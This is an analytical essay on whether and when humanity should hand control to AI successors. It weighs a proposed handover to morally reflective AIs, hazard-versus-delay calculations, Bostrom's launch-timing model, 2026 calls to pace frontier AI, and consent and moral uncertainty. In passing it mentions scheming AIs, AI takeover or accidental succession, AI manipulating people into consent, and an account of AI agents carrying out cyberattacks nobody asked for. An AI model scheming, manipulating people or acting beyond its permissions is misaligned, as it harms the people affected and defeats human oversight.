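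The comment is a fair warning to anyone with unusual values. Someone whose main concern is preventing suffering shouldn't treat a choice humans make in a thousand years as their own. But AI successors might not share that person's values either, so the comment's point favours acting now only if there is reason to trust the AIs more than future humans.

### Letting AIs answer the question

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for Forethought by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that study moral questions and change their priorities in response to good arguments. It argues that such AIs could be more virtuous than people, because their designers can aim for virtue and evolution didn't. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to manage very rapid technological change. Bentham's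 Bulldog, who also wrote *For A Deep Reflection*, doubts that humans will ever act on surprising moral conclusions. Most people ignore the suffering of wild animals, for example, and would probably keep ignoring it even if a superintelligence told them it mattered.

The essay compares three kinds of future. In an optimal world, everything is arranged according to the right values. In a compromise world, AIs find an arrangement that is good according to all reasonable values. An unguided world is like the present one, where nobody optimizes for either. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than 10 percent of the value of an optimal one, that an unguided world has less than 10 percent of the value of a compromise world, and that humans who keep control will probably end up with an unguided world.

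If these guesses are right, they favour patience. Raising the chance of an optimal rather than an unguided world by one percentage point would be worth about as much as an entire unguided future, and would justify a delay of more than 50 million years at Ord's rate. An extra century of testing would lose very little by comparison. But delay would be unwise if it made people less likely ever to hand over, because a one-point drop in that chance would lose as much value as the one-point rise would add. Bentham's Bulldog worries that efforts to prevent a near-term handover could prevent one forever.

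The essay says it is mainly about whether to hand over, not when, but its conditions rule out doing so soon. The handover would require strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They should have stable preferences, be intelligent enough for the decisions they are given, be good at philosophy, and be unwilling to lock in their current values. They should also have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then gone through a period in which humans made the most important decisions in consultation with them. Governments could require AIs from several leading companies to agree on a plan before it went ahead, so that no company could secretly favor its own interests.

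Philosophical ability would be the hardest of these to test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But the essay also says that philosophers haven't agreed on the questions that matter most, so they have no agreed answers to grade the AIs against. AIs trained to please philosophers might learn to be persuasive instead of right. Agreement between AIs from different companies would also be weaker evidence if they had all learned from much the same human writing.

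If a handover did come early, Bentham's Bulldog would want a legal process through which humans could take power back. The handover would then be a trial, which works only while humans can take power back without the AIs' consent. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that leaving humans in charge is risky, since they have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and asks why starting with AIs and perhaps returning power to humans would be riskier. One reason is that human rulers die and lose wars, while AIs could copy themselves and keep their values from drifting. Bad rule by AIs could therefore last much longer, unless human rulers used AI to entrench themselves in the same way.

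Bentham's Bulldog also rejects leaving humans in charge with AIs as advisers, and compares giving humans a veto to letting a beginner veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. The comparison seems fair for ordinary decisions by proven AIs. But a veto that covered only irreversible steps would mostly cause delays, which do almost no harm on a cosmic scale, and it would protect people if the tests had missed something. There is also time for humans to review these steps, because the decision to give up control for good doesn't have to be made within seconds, as the response to a cyberattack might.

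The essay therefore supports a gradual, tested handover in which humans make the decisions with AI advice along the way. One of its preferred routes is less cautious than its conditions suggest. If people gave digital minds political rights, these minds could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions, without humans giving up control at any single moment. Bentham's Bulldog defends this as an extension of liberal principles to beings whose welfare matters. That defense works only if the AIs are conscious, so people would need to determine whether they are before the new voters outnumbered them.

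## What can go wrong while we wait

Testing AIs and reflecting on their value could take decades or centuries, and a catastrophe in the meantime could leave nobody to make the decision. If the hazard h, the yearly probability of such a catastrophe, is 0.1 percent, each year of waiting loses a thousandth of the expected future. That is over five million times the fraction lost per year of delay because cosmic expansion puts galaxies out of reach, which is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

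Nobody can measure h directly. The EA Forum comparison mentioned earlier puts it at 0.1 percent per decade, or about 0.01 percent a year. Someone who expects engineered pandemics or a war between nuclear powers to become much more likely might put it at 1 percent a year. Even the lower figure is over 500,000 times the annual loss from delaying expansion, so almost all of the expected loss from waiting comes from this risk.

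### Adding hazard to the example

In the worked example, the human future is worth 0.4, replacing humanity now is worth 0.5, and choosing after learning the truth is worth 0.7. Suppose that a catastrophe during the wait leaves nothing, and that replacing humanity now would avoid the hazard. (The 0.4 is the value of the human future from the end of the wait onwards, so it already allows for later dangers.) The chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), and waiting is better as long as

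0.7 × e^(−ht) > 0.5.

Waiting is better than choosing now until the accumulated risk reaches about 29 percent. If the evidence is right only 70 percent of the time, choosing after the wait is worth 0.55, and the limit drops to about 9 percent. The table converts these limits into years.

| Hazard per year | Longest wait that beats replacing now, with perfect information | The same, with evidence that is right 70% of the time |
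|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,365 years | 953 years |
| 0.1% | 336 years | 95 years |
| 1% | 34 years | 9.5 years |

These are break-even points, not recommended waits. If people could get the same answer in 20 years instead of 300, they should wait only 20.

The calculation's assumption that replacement ends the hazard counts against waiting. AI civilizations could also have wars and accidents. Suppose they would face the same 0.1 percent hazard forever, and that every year of civilization counts equally. Waiting then adds no danger, and loses only what AIs would have achieved beyond what humans did in the meantime. The limits on waiting rise from 336 to about 1,100 years with perfect information, and from 95 to about 405 years with the weaker kind.

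A permanent hazard also reduces what is at stake. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a civilization can expect to last only 1,000 years, too short to settle many galaxies. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this kind of reasoning in *High risk, low reward*, and according to a summary by Harris, he finds that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. Anyone who wants a quick succession to escape danger therefore has to explain why AIs would be much safer from catastrophe than humans.

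The hazard may also change during the wait. In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom describes a model by Aschenbrenner in which humanity is advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth can shorten this period. If h starts at 0.1 percent and halves every 50 years, the total risk over all future time is about 7 percent. That is below both limits, so the hazard would never make waiting worse than replacing humanity now. The hazard might follow such a path if society postponed succession but kept developing other technology, while freezing all technology might keep society at its most dangerous level.

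Some disasters would leave a civilization behind. An AI system could take over by accident, for example, or a rival could carry out a succession while everyone else was still studying the question. Let b be the average value of a succession that nobody else chose, and let c be the chance of one during the wait. With perfect information and no other hazard, waiting beats replacing now if

0.7 × (1 − c) + b × c > 0.5.

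If the unchosen successors would be as good on average as the ones people could deliberately build today, b is 0.5 and waiting is better for any c below 100 percent. If b is 0.2, waiting is better only if c is below 40 percent. So Barnett's point that a takeover need not waste the future also applies to accidental successions.

### When to stop waiting

Binder worked out in 2021 how long to wait before launching a superintelligence that might be unsafe. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best time comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The derivation is short. Let p(t) be the probability that a launch at time t goes well. Humanity has to survive until then, so the overall chance of success is

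W(t) = e^(−ht) × p(t).

If p′(t) is the rate at which p is rising, W changes at a rate of

e^(−ht) × (p′(t) − h × p(t)).

This is positive, meaning that a little more waiting helps, as long as

p′(t) / p(t) > h.

For example, suppose the risk that a launch goes wrong starts at 20 percent and safety work reduces it at a rate of 10 percent a year. If h is 0.1 percent, the best time to launch is after about 30 years, when the risk has fallen to 1 percent. If h is 1 percent, the best time is after about 8 years, when the risk has fallen to 9 percent. Slower progress can make a longer wait worthwhile, but only up to a point. If h is 0.1 percent and safety work reduces the risk at less than 0.4 percent a year, people gain nothing by waiting.

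An AI succession requires a broader version of the rule, because people would also be learning whether they wanted one. Let G(t) be the expected value of making the best choice at time t with the evidence and safety techniques available by then. Waiting also loses the fraction d each year through cosmic expansion. People should therefore wait while

yearly proportional gain in G > h + d.

The argument for waiting doesn't justify waiting forever. In the worked example, G can never exceed 0.7, however much people learn, so the yearly gain must eventually shrink towards zero. The hazard and the loss from expansion don't have to shrink with it.

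Suppose the evidence starts no better than a coin flip and its error rate falls at 2 percent a year, halving about every 35 years. If h is 0.1 percent, the best time to decide is after about 100 years, when the evidence is right 93 percent of the time. Allowing for the hazard, that wait is worth 0.60, compared with 0.50 for replacing humanity now. If h is 1 percent, the evidence improves too slowly to justify any wait. Even if h is zero, so that lost galaxies are the only loss from waiting, the best wait is finite, at about 875 years.

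The same example shows that people can't apply the rule by looking only one year ahead. For the first 11 years, the evidence is less than 60 percent reliable, which is too weak to change the choice. Anyone who checked only the coming year's gain would find none and stop studying, even though the full century of study would be well worth its risk. They need to compare what they expect to learn over the whole period with the risk that would accumulate over it.

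Reaching the stopping point also doesn't commit anyone to a succession. If the evidence is bad, people stop waiting by choosing the human future, and can then work on making it safe.

The gain from waiting is hard to estimate. A company that wants to launch can claim that further research would teach nothing, and an institute that depends on research grants can always promise an important result next year. People could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what they expect to learn by a certain date, and shortening the wait if the results don't come.

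### Waiting that closes the option

The rule is useful only if people can still act after the wait. In the worked example without any hazard, waiting was worthwhile as long as the chance of a permanent ban was below two thirds with perfect information, or one third with the weaker evidence. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year over a 50-year wait lowers these limits to about 58 and 16 percent.

A ban might also make the human future worse. The institutions that enforced it could become a lasting tyranny, lowering the value of the human future from 0.4 to 0.1. Even without any hazard, waiting would be better only if the chance of that outcome were below one in three with perfect information, or one in nine with the weaker evidence.

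Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many would increase the hazard. Development could continue in secret or in less cooperative states. A national security exemption could shift AI work from companies to the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Countries that had agreed to pause could cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. An economic slump could lead people to think they can gain only at others' expense. And if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI capabilities could jump once it ended.

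Other items on the list would reduce what people learned. Regulators might demand paperwork that did nothing about the real dangers. A pause that came too early could look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Even an unsuccessful campaign could do damage. If no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to those who had warned of one. The campaign could also radicalise some supporters, or provoke AI companies into marginalising safety researchers.

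Two risks concern the option itself. A government that builds a powerful apparatus to enforce a pause may move towards totalitarianism, and a pause that was meant to be brief may become what Bostrom calls a "de facto permaban". He suggests two ways a pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. People often give far more weight to immediate drawbacks than to distant ones, so they might postpone the launch every time its date arrived. Or the people with influence over the decision might always be healthy and fairly young, with decades left to live, because others like them would replace them as they aged.

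Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers. He allows that calls for a pause could do some good even if they failed, for instance by increasing funding for safety work, but he considers the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible". These dangers are a reason to design a delay carefully, but they would be a reason for immediate replacement only if they added up to more than the margins above.

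Postponing only the succession would avoid some of these dangers. If people kept building AI for medicine and industry, they would have little reason to expect a slump or a sudden jump in capabilities, and they could keep learning from the systems they built. But someone would still have to check that no developer was handing over power, so the danger from the enforcers would remain. And if humans can't control AIs above a certain level of capability, delaying a succession also means not building those AIs, which brings back most of the dangers.

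Stagnation could close the option even without a ban. A society that stopped making progress might keep its legal right to carry out a succession but lose the people and factories it would need. It would also still face the risk of catastrophe. At 0.1 percent a year, that risk would reach 18 percent over two centuries, and the wait would not lead to a better decision that made up for it.

One safeguard is to give any moratorium an expiry date, so that its supporters have to win the argument again to renew it. This protects against a ban persisting through habit, but not against rulers who can renew it whenever they like. An expiry date also gives impatient developers a date to prepare for.

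### Whether anyone can make everyone wait

Restraint by one developer leaves the others free to act. Suppose there are five, and each has a 2 percent chance a year of starting an irreversible succession. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is 64 percent. If one developer holds off completely, the figure falls only to 55 percent, and if four do, it is still 18 percent. This is why the leaders of AI companies can agree that progress is too fast and still not slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation.

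Bostrom thinks the least troublesome kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. It needs no new authority, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead, so such a pause would be short. A government moratorium could last longer, and a strictly enforced international one could last longest. The international moratorium would leave nowhere for development to continue, which would make it effective but could also make it permanent.

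The delays that people in the industry discussed during 2026 were mostly short, and they were meant to make AI safe, not to settle whether AIs should succeed us. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They also wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the frontier (Fortune, 2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that strongly endorses the request, also describes it as a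 call to prepare for future coordination. The argument for waiting therefore assumes an ability to wait that the signatories were still asking for.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AIs have begun to speed up the development of their own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, whose targets included the AI platform Hugging Face. He thinks an "extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. The stopping rule likewise implies that a year of delay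 is worth more when there is more to find out.

A two-year delay would be easy to justify if it worked. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it adds 0.2 percent to the accumulated risk. If the arrival of very powerful AI would otherwise have an 80 percent chance of going well, the delay has to raise that chance to about 80.2 percent to offset the added risk. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, it has to raise it to 81.6 percent. Two years is probably too short to settle whether AIs are conscious or who may decide on a succession, but the delay could help prevent an accidental succession, after which humans could no longer decide those questions.

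Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported Amodei's essay. OpenAI had by then paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks.

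In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

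*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) likens Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Six waiting periods of 14 days would add up to 84 days. The proposed legal minimum would give 12 to 18 months, much closer to Amodei's original "year or two", but only if the law bound every leading developer.

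The length of delay needed depends on how hard the safety problem is. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* attributes to Amodei the view that good operational practice and a moderate amount of caution can make the risks acceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making them very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a sufficient slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer of an agreement was serious. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

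The governments that would have to agree to a slowdown showed little interest in September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected one and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei had given Beijing some reason for suspicion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

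Governments can already hold back AI products within their own jurisdictions. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of another model after officials assessed its capabilities. These interventions don't show that a government could also stop a company or another country from training a model in secret.

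Binder's rule suggests why some governments would be tempted to break an agreement. A government that fears for its own survival faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole. If it sees a 5 percent yearly chance of being destroyed, and safety work reduces the danger of its AI by 10 percent a year, its own interest is best served by launching once that danger falls to 33 percent. For humanity, with a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent, the right threshold is 1 percent. Safety research could then backfire by making the AI safe enough for a desperate government to launch while it is still too dangerous for everyone else. Easing the conflicts that threaten such governments would do more to keep the option open than another safety technique.

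Rivals who were about equally advanced might still reach a limited agreement. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Neither would fall behind the other, and the agreement would end unless both chose to extend it. They would have to renew it many times to cover a century of reflection, and either could leave at each renewal.

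## What waiting costs people alive now

A decade of delay loses almost nothing on a cosmic scale, but ten years is a large part of a human life. Concern for people alive now can favor either waiting or proceeding. Waiting protects them from a succession that would kill them, but if it also postpones medicine that only advanced AI could develop, some of them will die of diseases they might have survived.

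### From a remark in 2003 to a model in 2026

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed, but he added that those with a person-affecting view can't simply follow this advice. On that view, extinction is bad because it would cut existing lives short, by about 40 years on average, not because it would prevent future ones. Speed also matters because ageing might be halted within decades, and people who lived to see that could gain enormously. Bostrom thought nobody could justify putting the chance of this below 1 percent. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, also lists the person-affecting perspective as a reason for speed.

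In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom turned the remark into a model. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, which comes to about 62 million a year. Launching superintelligence is therefore less like Russian roulette, he argues, than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, and people could then expect to live another 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

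(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. Someone who faces a constant yearly risk m can expect to live another 1/m years, so the fraction compares the life people already have with the life they might gain. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 percent. If medicine added only 20 years and quality stayed the same, it would fall to 33 percent.

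These limits assume that everyone gets the treatment. A reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that only billionaires might. If 1 percent of people lived another 1,400 years and the rest another 40, the average would be about 54 years, and the limit would fall from 97 to 25 percent. Bostrom told another reader that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable", because the calculation shows only when a launch raises life expectancy.

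### How long the living should wait

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose safety work reduces the risk at a rate r. Another year of waiting then makes the launch safer, but exposes everyone to another year's risk of dying before it happens. In Bostrom's model, the two balance when the risk of a failed launch has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 19 percent. That takes 8 months if the risk starts at 20 percent and a little over 9 years if it starts at 50 percent.

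Under almost the same assumptions about safety, the previous section's stopping rule meant waiting about 30 years and launching at a 1 percent risk. The only danger there was a 0.1 percent yearly hazard to humanity, whereas here each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder likewise found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that a larger risk could be rational for selfish actors.

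The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The last two columns also include the 3 percent discount rate.

| Starting risk | Yearly cut in risk | Counting years of life | With a 3% discount rate | If life after launch is twice as good | The same, with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
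| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting favours waiting here because most of the gain is far in the future. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years of life shrink to the equivalent of 33, and 40 years shrink to 18, so the 97 percent limit falls to 44 percent. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, an impatient person also wants it to start sooner. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and life after the launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 3 percent shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 6.7 years.

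Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once. Bostrom therefore also runs the model with risk aversion, making each extra year of life worth a little less than the one before. The resulting waits, shown in the last column, are up to about five years longer than those in the column before it.

The model's constant risk of death overstates how many people would die during a short wait. If 2.5 percent of 8 billion people died each year, that would be 200 million deaths, more than three times the real number. People may have about forty years left on average, but most of their deaths will come late in that period. With the actual death rate of about 0.8 percent a year in the formula, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 6 percent, and if the risk starts at 20 percent, the wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The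 wait shortens somewhat because today's population would age in the meantime, but it is still years. Even with a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good, the advice changes from launching now to waiting about two years.

### A pause when the system exists

Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after AI developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study that system and use it in their work. In most of his scenarios, risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 or 10 percent a year after that. The first two periods together roughly halve the risk. Many of his recommended pauses therefore end when one of those periods does, after either 3.6 months or 1.3 years.

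Bostrom sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away and the starting risk is 20 percent. If people could speed up development without limit, the best plan would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. But if the developer can't keep control of the finished system, or rivals won't allow a pause, building it early only brings the danger forward.

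Safety tests can improve the decision. Bostrom supposes that people initially consider seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely. Researchers test the system each time safety work cuts the remaining risk by another fifth, and its probability of failing equals its actual risk. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten, so the tests mostly identify very dangerous systems.

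The best policy is then a rule that sets the launch time according to test results. In a scenario where later safety progress is slow, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In a scenario where later progress is twice as fast, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 percent, because people no longer delay systems that keep passing tests. Expected value rises by 3 to 4 percent in both scenarios.

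### Objections to counting years of life

People's interests also conflict in ways the average doesn't show. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch after about 4 months, and someone with 60 years left after almost 13 years. Bostrom says that the old, sick, poor and miserable generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the wait. The view that a life is complete at around seventy would lengthen the wait, but he suspects that this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

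People also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Kulveit replied to Bostrom that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but added that concern for elderly parents favours speed. One reader recalculated the results for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 percent.

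Other critics reject the approach altogether. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the paper's moral stance to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and was working out what one part of a more complex ethics implies. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he worries about AI killing him before he reaches 65, so not everyone past middle age feels that faster AI development would benefit them.

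### The medicine needs surviving patients

Barnett argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would almost certainly be powerful enough to transform medicine, perhaps by curing ageing. Delaying it by years or decades would therefore mean that many people die who could have lived much longer. Someone who thinks AI is more likely than not to cause extinction should still want a delay, but Barnett thinks acceleration is the more practical choice for anyone who puts the risk below about 15 percent.

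This argument can't support a replacement that kills people, because the people killed wouldn't get the medical care. In Bostrom's model, such a replacement counts as a failed launch, the outcome with probability x, however good the successors' lives are. Killing everyone would also cause as many deaths as all causes now do in about 130 years. Barnett's other argument, that an AI takeover needn't waste the cosmos, is about the value of the successors' lives. Someone who favors replacement can't use the successors' happiness to excuse the deaths and the survivors' medicine to justify the hurry, because people get the medicine only in a future where they aren't killed.

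A gradual replacement could deliver the medicine. Suppose everyone now alive received it and then freely chose not to have children. At a yearly death rate of one in 1,400, 8 billion people would take roughly 32,000 years to die out. Even if nobody settled space until then, at Ord's rate the delay would lose only about six millionths of the affectable universe.

The case for speed is hardest to answer when humans survive the succession. Bostrom notes that even misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be above 97 percent. People who cared only about their own health and lifespan might accept AI rule in return for 1,400 years of life, although the AIs would then decide whether to provide it. Another reader of Bostrom's paper argued that AI could also leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it. Bostrom's model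 includes no outcome worse than death. If lives in servitude were as long as lives after a success, and as bad as those were good, a 1 percent chance of servitude would cancel out a 1 percent chance of success.

Delaying a succession harms people alive now only if it also delays the medicine, which would happen if humans can't control the AI that the medicine requires. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they can't, and that an immediate handover would end all deaths at once. Each year of delay would then mean 6.2 million more deaths on average. This is an upper estimate, because no new treatment reaches everyone at once and the handover itself could kill people, but the number is too large to ignore even if it is tiny relative to everything at stake in the long-term future.

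Medical progress would also lower the risk of dying while waiting. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence. They could then spend 50 years on safety with less risk of death than 10 years would carry now. He models this possibility but does not estimate how likely it is, which several readers thought a serious omission. He replied to one of them that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. A society that wants to postpone succession therefore has a strong reason to spend heavily on that kind of AI.

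### Whose consent would be enough

Kulveit also objected that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences, as if a planner could decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that his analysis could inform the final decision, which the patient would presumably make. But humanity is many patients, and on the rights-based view, one patient's consent can permit a surgeon to risk that patient's life, but not the life of another who has refused.

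Later consent could make some kinds of succession permissible, because people can waive many of their own claims. They would need to understand what they were agreeing to and be able to refuse without punishment. They would not have consented if an AI had manipulated them into agreeing, or if a government had made food or medicine conditional on their agreement. They should also be able to change their minds for as long as possible.

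Whose consent a succession needs depends on what it would do. If it would kill people or forcibly convert them into digital minds, each of them would have to agree, and neither a majority nor their parents could agree for them. Unanimity is practically impossible, since 8,000 people would object even if only one in a million refused. A transfer of political control is different, because societies routinely make decisions that bind people who voted against them. But those people can usually campaign to reverse the decision. A majority that permanently gave up control would take that chance away from the minority, from everyone born later and from its own members if they changed their minds, so an ordinary vote seems too weak a basis for doing so.

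At a minimum, objectors could demand that nobody kill them or alter their minds, and that they keep enough land and sunlight to live on and raise children. They would also need protection that didn't depend on the AIs' continued goodwill. A reserve of the kind Bostrom and others have proposed could meet most of these demands using a tiny share of cosmic resources. With such a reserve, objectors would have a weaker case for forbidding others to merge with machines or create AI civilizations elsewhere.

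They could also object to the risk. People already expose each other to small risks without asking, for instance by driving, but few would think it acceptable to impose a 20 percent chance of killing everyone that way. In the calculation of life expectancy, x can stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of people who die. One of Bostrom's readers noted that certain death for 97 percent of people, with long lives for the rest, therefore gets the same score as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat going out and killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance. On a rights-based view there certainly are, but the people whom a risky launch might kill could still complain that nobody asked them.

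People who are sick now also have claims. Most rights-based views treat killing as worse than failing to save, so declining to build a dangerous AI that could help a dying patient doesn't wrong the patient as killing a bystander would wrong the bystander. It is harder to defend a ban that stops willing doctors from treating willing patients with AI that endangers nobody else. A minority that objects to a succession can reasonably demand protection from it, but it isn't entitled to block every use of AI that might save someone.

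### There will always be people alive

If a violent replacement this year would wrong everyone now alive, one in a hundred years would wrong everyone alive then. Nearly all of those people would exist only because of the delay, but they would have the same claim not to be killed. Waiting only changes who the victims are, so someone who objects to replacement because it violates rights should be satisfied with a delay only if the later succession wrongs nobody.

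Voluntary extinction or a handover that left objectors a secure reserve could meet that condition. Waiting can help by giving people time to find out who objects, design the reserve and test its protections. But it does nothing for the objectors' rights if the plan is still to kill them at the end.

Life-extending medicine would affect who could consent to a later succession. If AI under human control extended lives to 1,400 years, about 93 percent of the people who received the treatment would still be alive a century later, and any of them who had refused a succession could be asked again. Without the treatment, almost all of them would be dead, so a government that held a referendum in 2030 and carried out the result in 2130 would be replacing people who had never voted.

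## Waiting under uncertainty between consequences and rights

A consequentialist who expects to learn little by waiting has reason to hurry, but on the rights-based view, a violent replacement wrongs its victims whenever it happens. Someone who finds both views partly convincing has to choose without knowing which is right.

### Averaging over moral theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give two reasons not to follow whichever moral theory seems most likely. The first is that the result depends on how finely theories are divided. Suppose someone has 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. If she follows the more likely theory, she kills. But if she splits her 60 percent equally between two slightly different versions of utilitarianism, the theory that forbids killing becomes the most likely,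 even though both versions still favour killing. The second reason is that the rule ignores how much is at stake. If an act is slightly better on a theory with 51 percent credence and gravely wrong on one with 49 percent, it seems reckless to go ahead.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord instead recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by one's credence in each. People usually handle uncertainty about facts this way, and the three philosophers argue that they should handle moral uncertainty the same way. Someone may be unsure whether chickens are persons without knowing whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before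 deciding whether to eat one. People who wonder whether an AI is a person are in much the same position.

Let p be one's credence in the rights-based view, and suppose that the consequentialist view gets the rest. If C and R are choiceworthiness on the consequentialist and rights-based views, then

expected choiceworthiness of replacing now = (1 − p) × C(replace) + p × R(replace)

expected choiceworthiness of waiting = (1 − p) × C(wait) + p × R(wait).

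Waiting is better if

p × [R(wait) − R(replace)] > (1 − p) × [C(replace) − C(wait)].

The first bracket is how much worse replacement is than waiting if the rights-based view is right. The second is how much is lost by waiting if consequentialism is right. With equal credence in the two views, waiting is the better choice if the first bracket is larger, and replacement is better if the second is larger.

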